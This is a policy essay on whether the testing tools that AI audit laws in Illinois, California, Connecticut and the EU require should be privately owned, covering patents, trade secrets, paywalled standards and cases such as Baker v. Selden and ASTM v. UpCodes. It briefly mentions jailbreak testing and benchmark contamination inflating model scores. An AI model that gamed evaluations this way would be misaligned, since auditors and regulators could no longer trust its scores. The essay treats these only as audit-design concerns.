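# Should the verification tools that AI safety law requires be proprietary?

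## What can be owned in a verification tool, and what it means to require one

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by someone outside that company. Until recently, such audits happened only when a developer agreed to them, but legislators have begun to require them. Illinois, for example, will require them for the largest developers from 2028. Auditors work with verification tools, which include written procedures, programs, sets of test questions, scoring rules and sometimes devices. Most of these tools can have an owner. A tool is proprietary when its owner can charge for it, restrict its use or refuse to provide it. This causes little trouble in an ordinary market, where a customer who dislikes the terms can buy something else, but a customer can't do that when the law requires a particular tool.

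Suppose a state rule requires every new model to be tested, by a named method, for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. One firm developed that method. It wrote the manual, patented one step, sells the program that runs the test and keeps the test prompts secret. It also sells audits. If a developer hires a different auditor, that auditor needs its competitor's permission to run the required test, and the competitor can refuse or charge whatever it wants.

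The case is invented, but firms already own pieces of this kind. HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, advertises 25 granted patents behind a product line that includes automated red teaming (simulated attacks on a model to find its weak points). A U.S. patent from January 2025, listed in Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025*, concerns "provable provenance" for assessments of AI models. These examples show that firms think testing methods are worth patenting, but they don't establish how much of the field patents cover, since a count of patents doesn't measure their breadth.

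### Six layers and four kinds of right

A single tool usually bundles several things that the law treats differently. Rights vary by country; under U.S. law they fall roughly like this.

| Layer | Right that usually controls it | What the owner can forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Copyright | Copying or distributing the text |
| Method | Patent or trade secret | With a patent, any use of the method; with a secret, taking it by theft, deceit or breach of confidence |
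| Software | Copyright, trade secret and a licence contract | Copying the program, seeing its source code, using it outside the licence |
| Test items | Trade secret and contract | Seeing, keeping or passing on the questions |
| Scoring rule and pass mark | Secrecy or contract, seldom copyright | Seeing how a score came about |
| Access to results | Contract | Sharing or publishing the findings |

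Copyright in a standard covers its text but not the procedure it describes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* gives the example of a book about a new system for food processing. Copyright lets the author stop others from copying the words and pictures, but not from processing food that way.

The leading case on this point concerns an accounting tool for public bodies. Charles Selden, chief accountant to the treasurer of Hamilton County, Ohio, devised a ledger that put all the entries for a transaction in one place. *Commentary on Baker v. Selden (1879)* (Bracha, 2008) recounts that Selden licensed the system to his county in 1865 and hoped to sell it as far up as the U.S. Treasury. He applied for a patent but never got one. W.C.M. Baker, a county auditor elsewhere in Ohio, published similar forms in 1867, charged much less, and within about four years had more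 than 40 counties as customers. Selden died in debt, and his widow sued for infringement of the copyright in his book and won at trial.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Baker v. Selden*. Justice Bradley reasoned that the Patent Office examines an invention for novelty before it grants a monopoly, but nobody examines a book, so letting an author own a method merely by describing it would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public". He added that where nobody can practise a method without using the same ruled lines and headings, the public may use those too. Congress wrote the rule that copyright does not cover methods into the Copyright Act in 1976. Bracha notes that a few later courts ignored the rule or read it narrowly, so it is not completely reliable, but the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, still states it plainly.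 In the jailbreak case, then, copyright alone would let the owner stop the rival auditor from photocopying the manual but not from following it.

A patent lets its owner exclude others from making, using or selling an invention for up to 20 years from filing, according to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Even an auditor who later works out the same method independently needs a licence. In exchange, the inventor must clearly describe how to make and use the invention. The USPTO publishes most applications about 18 months after filing, and granted patents on the day of issue. Abstract ideas cannot be patented, but some business methods can, and it is hard to predict whether a given procedure for testing models would qualify. A U.S. patent has no force abroad. The federal government may also use any patented invention without permission, according to USPTO guidance, provided it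 compensates the owner. A government laboratory could therefore run the jailbreak test itself and pay the owner afterwards, while a private auditor working for a developer would ordinarily need a licence first. Owners of patents on technical standards often promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

A trade secret, unlike a patent, is protected only while it stays secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any technical or business information can qualify, including methods and program code, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. It requires no examination or publication, and the protection has no fixed term. The protection is also weaker than a patent's, because the law forbids theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy but allows reverse engineering (taking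 a product apart to learn how it works) and independent discovery. An inventor has to choose between the two, because publishing a patent ends the secret. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, a law firm's note for AI developers, describes that choice as harder than it was, since rivals have become better at reverse engineering and the EU's AI Act imposes duties to disclose. The note is about models, but a seller of tests faces the same choice.

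That freedom to imitate is less useful once a rule names a specific tool. A rival may lawfully rebuild a secret test, but the result is a different test, so it does not satisfy the rule.

Several rights apply to software at once. Copyright protects the code, though a competitor may write a new program that does the same job. Most sellers also withhold the source code and bind customers with licences. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) observe in *Double Blind Evals* that the evaluation code an auditor runs on a model often contains trade secrets, as the developer's code does.

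Keeping test questions secret serves a purpose besides revenue, so there is a good case for it whatever one thinks of secret methods. If the questions reach a developer, they can end up in the next model's training data, and the model then scores well because it has seen the answers. This is called contamination. Trask and colleagues cite one investigation that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another that found more inflated scores in larger models. Testing through a developer's ordinary online interface does not avoid the risk, because the developer receives the prompts in plain text. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to honour them.

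Scoring rules look hard to own, because the U.S. Copyright Office's regulation *Material not subject to copyright* excludes methods and blank scorecards. In practice, though, the rule is often hidden inside a program. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, presents Aymara AI, a commercial platform that turns a written safety policy into hostile prompts, sends them to a model and has a second AI grade the replies. Contreras reports checking the grader against human judgments, but one company still supplies the questions, the software and the grading, so a customer who doubts a score has to doubt all three. The pass mark, by contrast, is a decision about how much risk to accept, and Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, advises evaluators to set it before they run the test. There seems to be little reason for a tool's seller to make that decision.

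Control of the results comes almost entirely from contracts. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually share non-public information with outsiders under individually negotiated agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A tool's owner could write similar limits into its licence. An auditor might then need consent from both the developer and the tool's owner before telling anyone the results.

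### How strongly a rule can require a tool

A mandate is a legal rule that requires a tool or makes every other route to compliance much harder. The strength of the mandate determines how much an owner's rights are worth.

The strongest mandate requires one specific product. Nobody can comply without it, so the owner's ordinary right to refuse a customer also lets the owner keep that customer from complying with the law.

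A presumption of conformity is a weaker kind of requirement, and European law uses it widely. A product that follows a harmonised standard (one that a European standards body wrote at the Commission's request) counts as meeting the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. A company may use another method, but it then has to prove that the method meets the requirement. The cost of that proof may be enough to make a small firm follow the standard, and the owner of anything essential to the standard can charge up to roughly that cost.

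A performance requirement specifies the result and leaves the method open. A rule might require a model to refuse 99 of 100 requests for help with a nerve agent and accept any measurement that the auditor can defend. Tool owners then have to compete, but only if more than one sound method exists, which is not a safe assumption in AI testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want evaluators to disclose when no validated method exists for a question they must answer. If only one method has been validated, a performance requirement is in effect a requirement to use the product that implements it.

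The weakest kind of requirement is a duty to hire an auditor, who then picks the tools and can drop one if its price rises or its quality falls. The Illinois law imposes this kind of duty. California's 2026 law on verification bodies requires even less, since developers don't have to hire one. Brundage and colleagues favour letting auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating whatever approach the company has preselected.

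A weak mandate can become stricter without a new statute. Kalkar and colleagues write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates as qualified to assess AI systems. They propose that a standards body list approved testing methods and that, as validated methods emerge, using them become a condition of designation. This is a sensible way to keep IVOs from relying on invalid methods. But if someone owns the first validated method, every IVO will need the owner's permission to use it. The proposal partly addresses this by offering grants for reusable methods and making the results available to all on equal terms.

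### Free to read, free to use, open to inspection, publicly owned

Arguments about "open" tools often run together four properties that can come apart.

Anyone can read the description of a patented method at the patent office, but anyone who uses the method without a licence infringes the patent. With Selden's ledger, any county could keep its books his way, but the instructions were in a copyrighted book that readers had to buy. Similarly, if a standard is behind a paywall today and nobody holds a patent on what it describes, anyone can use the method but must pay to read the standard.

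Inspection means that someone other than the owner can check how a tool behaves. It requires neither publication nor a right to use the tool. Trask and colleagues designed their pilot to allow this kind of inspection. They tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. The test ran inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. Each side may black out parts of its code. The enclave then confines those parts to a list of approved functions that cannot send data out, and the other side can verify this restriction without reading the hidden code. The guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the evaluator had to rely rather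 heavily on the chip maker. A developer learns from this inspection that the hidden code leaks nothing, but learns little about whether it scores fairly. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses similar hardware to certify which model, code and data went into a test and to publish the result in a public registry, but this certification does not show whether the test was any good.

Public ownership does not guarantee any of the other three. In a second test, Trask and colleagues ran the same model against prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body. The institute keeps its prompts private for the same reason MLCommons does, so outsiders cannot read or use them. Private owners, meanwhile, release much software that anyone may read, run and alter.

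### Three consequences and the evidence for them

Whether a required tool should be proprietary depends on what ownership does to auditor independence, to lock-in and to the credibility of results.

Bogen judges an assessment's independence by who controls which systems it covers, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are made public. The owner of a verification tool can gain some of that control, which is most worrying when the owner is the company being audited or a competitor of the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies, which banks chose and paid before the 2008 financial crisis and which gave top grades to securities built on risky mortgages. That example concerns who picks and pays the assessor, not who owns the tool. To test whether control of the tool does harm, one would want to compare the findings of auditors on equal pay, some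 using their own tools and some using tools the client controls, and to have a reliable recheck of what each group reported.

Lock-in means staying with a supplier because switching would cost more than a better offer would save. Evidence of it would be a price that rose after the rule took effect with no improvement in the product, a refusal to license competitors, or users who stayed when a better tool became available. A high price alone does not prove lock-in, since good tools are expensive to build.

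The usual claim about credibility is that people cannot trust a test they cannot examine. The U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration took that view in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), calling disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical to "comprehension, comparison, and credibility". It drew on public comments and existing literature, and had no measurements comparing open tools with closed ones. Better evidence would come from cases in which outsiders were later able to inspect a closed tool and found errors its owner had missed or concealed, or from repeated runs by different teams that showed whether their results agreed. This evidence has to be considered separately for each layer of a tool, because hiding the questions can make a score more believable, but hiding the scoring rule prevents anyone except the owner from checking whether it is right.

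## What current AI laws require and what they say about who owns the methods

None of the main AI verification laws in Illinois, California, Connecticut and the European Union requires a proprietary product by name. The closest American provision, in California, lets accountants comply by following a private professional association's standards. Otherwise, the laws use phrases such as "best practices", "widely recognized industry standards" and "state of the art", which oblige auditors and developers to use whatever their field comes to accept. If the field settles on one firm's tool, that tool could become compulsory in practice, and none of the American audit laws limits what its owner could then charge.

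### Illinois: a required audit without a required method

Illinois has the strictest of the American AI safety laws because it alone requires developers to undergo an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as otherwise broadly similar to the California and New York transparency laws. The audit requirement applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. A company that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

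The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it measures and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own tests. An auditor then checks whether the developer published the required documents and followed its framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not determine whether the model is safe, and has no power under the Act to make the developer replace a test that the auditor considers worthless.

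The auditor must conduct the audit according to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase or name a body whose standards apply. In American accounting, it usually means the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private association that owns the copyright in them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, and the federal Government Accountability Office, which has standards for audits of public programmes, both publish their standards online for free. The Attorney General, who enforces the Act, could accept any of these standards or read the phrase loosely as sound professional practice.

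The choice of standard has only a limited effect on who owns the methods, because all these standards deal with how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence, stays independent and reports. They contain no test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

A proprietary method is more likely to enter audits through the term "best practices." Kalkar and colleagues suggest building on ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells its standards, so an Illinois auditor would have to buy a copy to follow this one. The price is trivial for a firm that audits companies this large. It would be a bigger problem if the profession came to regard a patented or secret test as best practice, and the Act has no provision for that. Such customs may form early if developers run trial audits before the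 duty begins, as Levi and colleagues suggest.

The Act requires some openness about method. The auditor's report must describe the methodology, and the developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with "appropriate redactions". A developer may redact to protect its own trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The list doesn't include the trade secrets of a tool's seller. If an auditor licenses a secret scoring program from a third firm, then on a strict reading the developer must publish whatever the report discloses about that program, although "appropriate" is vague enough for the seller to argue otherwise. The seller would probably do better to use the licence to forbid the auditor from describing the program at all. The report might then give little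 more than the program's name, and it isn't clear whether that would count as describing the methodology.

State officials may not see much more than the public does. The developer sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for the report, the developer may redact it on the same grounds. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These presumably include the developer's own testing software, even if it is a trade secret, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read everything on its premises. But the Act gives no public official a clear right to check the auditor's account of the developer's tests.

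Illinois could also come to require a particular method through federal rules. Its emergency management agency must list federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict as the Act on incident reporting and third-party audits. A developer may declare that it will comply with one of those instead, and from then on any failure to meet the federal standard violates Illinois law. If federal guidance ever specified a particular evaluation tool, Illinois would enforce its use only against developers that had opted in, but its legislators would not have considered the tool.

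### California: the agency sees the methods and the public sees summaries

California regulates the verifiers but does not require developers to use them. SB 813, which became law in September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set up a scheme to designate IVOs. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' bill tracker (*SB 813*, 2026), requires each applicant to tell the agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The applicant chooses the methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent.

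A designated IVO reports every year to the agency and the Legislature, with summaries of its standards and methods. It may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions in any published version, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause doesn't specify whose trade secrets count, so an IVO could redact a method it owns or one it licenses from someone else.

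However, the redaction clause applies only to the annual reports, so the agency should see the methods proposed in each application in full before it designates anyone. This arrangement is better for secret tools than the Illinois one, because at least one public body can examine them. The benefit will depend on whether the agency hires people who can tell a sound benchmark from a poor one.

SB 813 requires the agency to publish its own criteria on its website. Before writing them, the agency must consider existing standards from standards bodies, professional auditors and AI companies. If it adopts a criterion by citing a standard that ISO sells, the law doesn't settle whether publishing the citation is enough. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Standards bodies usually require participants to disclose any patents that cover what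 they propose, but SB 813 has no such rule for these working groups.

SB 813 provides a mild incentive to use a recognised method. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may take into account that an audit followed a standard identified under the law, though this doesn't decide the case.

The earlier drafts, which CalMatters also reproduces, offered a much stronger incentive. In one, the state's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, and a developer whose model carried a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The next draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under either version, a company facing large damages claims would have had good reason to get certified, and the certifiers' tools would have been worth more to their owners as a result.

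A later draft would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, including representatives of AI businesses, academia, civil society, workers and accountants. The commission would have written the assessment standards itself and published them online, in one tier for minimum legal compliance and another for advanced safety. Outside experts could have submitted advanced standards for it to evaluate. Legislators dropped the commission. Under the final law, the agency identifies existing standards, and each IVO uses its own methods.

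Under the commission draft, anyone could have read the standards for free, but they might still have needed a licence to apply them. Another drawback was that an official standard is hard to replace when it turns out to be wrong, which is quite likely in a field with so few validated methods. The final law avoids committing the state to one method, but results from different IVOs may not be comparable, and outsiders have no right to read the methods in full.

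A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more widely. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the internal controls that California law requires for an AI system must first register with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), each registrant must file a standard operating procedure that lists the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. The agency publishes the filings, but auditors may redact trade secrets and, unlike IVOs under SB 813, don't have to give a reason. An auditor who advertises 95% accuracy must explain where the figure comes from, but auditors can avoid this requirement by making no such claims.

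AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. The audit report, with the evidence behind its results, goes to the audited company, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the rules on reports, and most of the rules on independence, by following the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards along with the state's accountancy law. This option ties compliance to documents that a private body owns, but it is available to only one profession, and the documents cover how to conduct an engagement without specifying how to test a model.

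AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including any safety tests or other assessments they designed or ran for the client. This rule doesn't cover an outside auditor who relies on software the client owns, but the law's general ban on relationships that impair independence might.

### Connecticut's pilot and the bills in Congress

Connecticut gives private verifiers the most freedom. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) takes effect in October 2027 and allows the state's Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends in March 2031. Each applicant proposes the harms it will check for and, for each risk, a definition of the acceptable level, the metrics, the target values and the testing protocol. Under the statute, the applicant drafts the risk standards and the department decides whether to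 approve the applicant, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the standards as set by the state. One firm could therefore own the test and the scoring rule and set the pass mark.

Applicants must also explain how their methods align, where appropriate, with guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ISO and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). NIST, a federal agency, publishes its guidance for free, while ISO and IEEE sell most of their standards. The department sees each applicant's methods in the application and receives data and annual reports afterwards. The statute requires an IVO to make companies take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public", but it doesn't define that phrase or list publishing methods among an IVO's duties.

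Joining the pilot is voluntary for developers, and those that join gain little. A company can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues it over injury or property damage, but cannot use it against the state. IVOs have more at stake because the commissioner may remove an IVO if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if a model it verified later causes the kind of harm the programme was supposed to prevent and the failure reflects a material deficiency in its methods. The risk of removal gives an IVO a reason to drop a bad tool, even one it owns.

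The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. Five IVOs with different methods could provide evidence on whether private tests agree, but only if at least two tested the same model, which the statute's evaluation criteria don't call for.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the bill-tracking service LegiScan lists it as pending before House committees (*US HB9925*, 2026). According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, an Under Secretary would license and oversee IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues write that the largest developers would face an assessment every six months.

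Policy Gradients, a policy publication that supports the bill, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, so that methods can change as the technology does. An IVO would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, while a separate auditor would certify whether the developer followed it. The IVO's question is much harder, and the IVO would have to rely more on its own tools because it cannot answer the question just by comparing the developer's conduct with the developer's documents.

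Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards. American law gives no copyright to works that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so anyone could copy CAISI's texts, but not any private benchmarks cited in them. A separate discussion draft from June 2026, the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", would put CAISI in charge of licensing IVOs and would override some state AI laws.

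Kalkar and colleagues report that an Ohio bill would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. The enacted laws mostly lack this useful provision, which would stop a verifier from continuing to use an outdated tool merely because it had already paid for it.

### The European Union: privately owned standards with a public fallback

The EU's AI Act relies more heavily on written standards, and so on the organisations that own them. Before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, it must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission publishes the reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, but not the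 text. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, control the text, and their national members sell it. The EU's Court of Justice called this arrangement into question in 2024.

How hard it is to prove conformity without a standard depends on the product. For hiring, credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company assesses itself whether or not it follows a standard. Article 43 allows makers of biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, to assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's equivalent. Otherwise, an outside body, called a notified body, must examine the system. For these companies, access to the standard is worth roughly the cost and delay of that examination.

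The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and expected them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. Largely for that reason, amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties to December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most companies have therefore not yet had to decide whether to follow the standards or prove conformity without them.

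Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, but only if the standards don't arrive or turn out to be inadequate. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity, and a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Because the Commission would adopt them as legislation, everyone could read and copy the text for free, though not freely use any patented method in it. None of the American laws contains a public fallback like this.

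The Act comes closer to requiring tools in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 obliges their developers to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't list any such tools. Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer can rely on a code of practice, which the Commission published for free in July 2025, or show that it complies by other adequate means. The risk is that a regulator might interpret "state of the art" to mean the leading commercial tool and treat a developer's failure to use it as a breach.

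Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate these models itself, either when the developer's documents leave doubts about compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model's programming interface or source code. The Act leaves the details, including how the Commission selects experts, to an implementing regulation.

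In these evaluations a public authority chooses the method, so a developer or its auditor can't pick a convenient one. But Article 92 doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its tests, and Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets. Some of this secrecy is desirable, because published tests can end up in a model's training data. If the AI Office rented its tests from a private seller, it would depend on that seller much as an auditor would, though a regulator has more bargaining power and a better chance of building its own tests.

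### Marking and detecting AI-generated content

Laws on AI-generated content require a different kind of tool, one that marks every image or recording with a signal others can detect. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". This is a performance requirement, so a provider may meet it with watermarks (hidden patterns in the content itself), signed metadata or another technique.

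The requirement that marks be "interoperable" works against that freedom. Marks from different providers are only useful to a newspaper or a social network if common software can read them, which tends to favour one shared specification. The best known comes from C2PA, an industry coalition, and its patent terms would matter a good deal if regulators came to expect everyone to use it.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, goes into more detail. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer users a visible label for images, video and audio, and embed a hidden one that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. Each provider must also supply a free tool that anyone can use to check whether its system made or altered a file. People must be able to upload a file or submit a link,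 and outside software must be able to query the tool automatically.

Often only one company can supply a detector for its hidden marks, because it holds the key to them. The legislature could not create competition, so it required providers to offer their detectors to the public for free. It did not require them to publish how the detectors work. A decent reason for this is that full details would help people remove the marks.

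Because access is free, outsiders can check such a detector without seeing its code. To measure how often it misses its own company's content, a researcher could generate a thousand images with the provider's system, crop and compress them, and count how many the tool recognises. Running it on photographs would show how often it raises a false alarm. The provider may impose reasonable limits on access for security reasons, however, and a strict limit on queries would make such tests much harder.

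Because each large provider supplies its own detector, someone who suspects that a picture is AI-generated may have to try them all. This arrangement works better for detection than it would for safety evaluation. A provider gains little by hiding its own watermark, but a developer that supplied the required test of its own model's dangers would have a strong incentive to make the test easy to pass.

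### How each law treats the layers of a tool

The laws address secrecy far more often than price. Only California's detection duty sets the terms on which a tool's owner must let others use it.

| Law | Written standard | Who picks the method and software | Who sets the pass mark | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | "Generally accepted auditing standards", with no body named | Developer for model tests, auditor for the audit | Developer, through its own thresholds | Audit report with methodology, after redactions |
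| California SB 813 (voluntary for developers) | Agency considers existing standards and publishes its criteria | IVO, which discloses its choices to the agency | Not specified | Method summaries in reports to the agency and Legislature, after redactions |
| California AB 1405 | "Widely recognized industry standards"; AICPA standards as an option for accountants | Auditor | Not specified | Auditor's operating procedure, after redactions |
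| Connecticut pilot (voluntary for developers) | IVO's own, aligned where appropriate with NIST, ISO or IEEE | IVO | IVO, subject to the state's approval of its application | No express duty to publish methods |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | CAISI would develop standards | Licensed IVO | IVO, which judges whether the framework is adequate | Developers' transparency reports, after redactions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Harmonised standards, with common specifications as a fallback | Company, or a notified body in some cases | Standard, or the company if it follows none | Reference to the standard for free, text usually for sale |
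| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Free code of practice until a standard exists | Developer, or the AI Office in its own evaluations | Developer, subject to the AI Office's review | No duty on the AI Office to publish its tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Technical standards as evidence of the state of the art | Provider | Act, in general terms | Machine-readable marks |
| California AI Transparency Act | "Widely accepted industry standards" for hidden labels | Provider | Not specified | Free use of the detector, without its code |

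## Court rulings on standards that the law cites but readers must pay for

Courts in the United States and the European Union have mostly sided with readers when a law requires a standard that a private body sells. American appeals courts have let outsiders post such standards online, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have free access to them. The rulings have not ended the copyright in a standard, and all of them concern written documents. They would help an AI auditor who can't afford a copy of a required testing procedure, but not one who needs the program that carries it out.

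The disputes come from incorporation by reference, in which a law adopts a privately written document by citing it instead of printing it. Governments like the practice because industry experts have already done the drafting. A city can cite a steel standard in one line instead of spending years writing its own. But the private body keeps its copyright and charges for copies, so a builder may have to pay to read rules that the law requires builders to follow.

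### What "reasonably available" means in federal rules

A U.S. federal agency needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register, who runs the government's official journal, before it can incorporate a document into a regulation. The Freedom of Information Act treats such a document as published if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected". The regulations at 1 CFR part 51 implement this test by requiring the agency to identify the exact edition, keep a copy for public inspection, summarise the document when it proposes the rule and explain how interested people can get it. If the publisher later issues a new edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its rule.

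A document can be "reasonably available" and still cost money. In 2012, law professors and others asked the Office of the Federal Register to define the phrase as free online access. The office refused in 2014 because it thought such a rule would exceed its authority.

Circular A-119, which the White House budget office revised in 2016, tells agencies to prefer standards from private consensus bodies to ones the government writes, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency can approve a standard that costs $200, but in judging availability it should consider the price, whether the publisher will offer free read-only access while the public comments on the rule, whether a free summary exists, and how much people need the text to scrutinise the agency's work.

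The test would matter for AI if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and an agency then cited an ISO standard in its licensing rules. The test would probably keep the agency from incorporating a secret scoring method, since part 51 is meant for published material that people can obtain. But it wouldn't stop the agency from requiring a company's product by name without incorporating a description of how it works. The test also doesn't bind the states, which have passed all the American AI audit laws so far.

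### From a Texas website to UpCodes

Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, wanted to post the building codes of two small towns, Anna and Savoy. Both had adopted a model code written by the nonprofit Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI). Veeck had trouble finding the towns' copies, so he bought the model code on disc for $72 and posted it as the towns' law. SBCCI objected, and in 2002 the full Fifth Circuit ruled for Veeck in *Veeck v. SBCCI*.

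Nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions held that nobody can own judges' opinions, and the majority in *Veeck* reasoned that the same goes for any enacted law, whoever drafted it. It also treated the text of an enacted code as a fact that people can express in only one way, and copyright doesn't protect facts. SBCCI kept its rights in the code as a model, but not as the law of Anna and Savoy. The majority added that a law which merely refers to an outside standard might be different. Most technical standards enter the law by reference, so *Veeck* did not settle whether they lose copyright protection.

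The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a related question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legal materials online, had copied Georgia's official code with its annotations, which include summaries of court decisions. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, had written the annotations for a state commission. The Court held, five to four, that Georgia couldn't own the copyright in the annotations, because officials who make law can't claim authorship under copyright law for what they produce in that role.

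The legal technology site LawNext points out that that doctrine doesn't settle the position of a standards body, which is not part of the government. If anything, the Court's focus on who wrote the text makes *Veeck* harder to defend, since the Fifth Circuit focused on whether the text had become law.

Later courts have therefore relied on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying of copyrighted works. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that a nonprofit could post standards incorporated into law for free. The judges saw little evidence that this harmed the market. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about 15 years, yet the three standards bodies that sued had no economic analysis showing a loss. Sales at one of them, ASTM International, had risen over that time.

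The Third Circuit then had to decide whether a business could do the same. UpCodes, a startup founded in 2016, runs a searchable online library of building codes. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026), anyone with a free account can read the documents, and paying customers can also bookmark, annotate and use AI tools on them. In 2024 UpCodes posted ten ASTM standards without a licence. The International Building Code cites all ten, and Philadelphia and other places have adopted that code, so the standards had indirectly become law. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and the Third Circuit affirmed the decision on April 7, 2026.

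American courts weigh four factors in a fair use case. One of them, the purpose of the copying, favoured UpCodes even though it had changed nothing in the text. The judges reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current good practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is, which it can't do without copying the text. UpCodes also posts only the editions that a law has adopted. The judges gave little weight to the fact that UpCodes makes money, because anyone can read the standards for free and its customers pay for the extra tools.

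The nature of the work strongly favoured UpCodes, since technical standards are factual and adoption into law moves them further from what copyright exists to protect. UpCodes copied each standard in full, but the building code adopts each one in full, so a reader needs all of it. ASTM had argued that the explanatory notes and appendices, which aren't mandatory, should stay behind the paywall. The court disagreed because this material can help people understand the mandatory parts. That would matter for an AI testing standard, where worked examples of how to score a model's answer might well be in an appendix.

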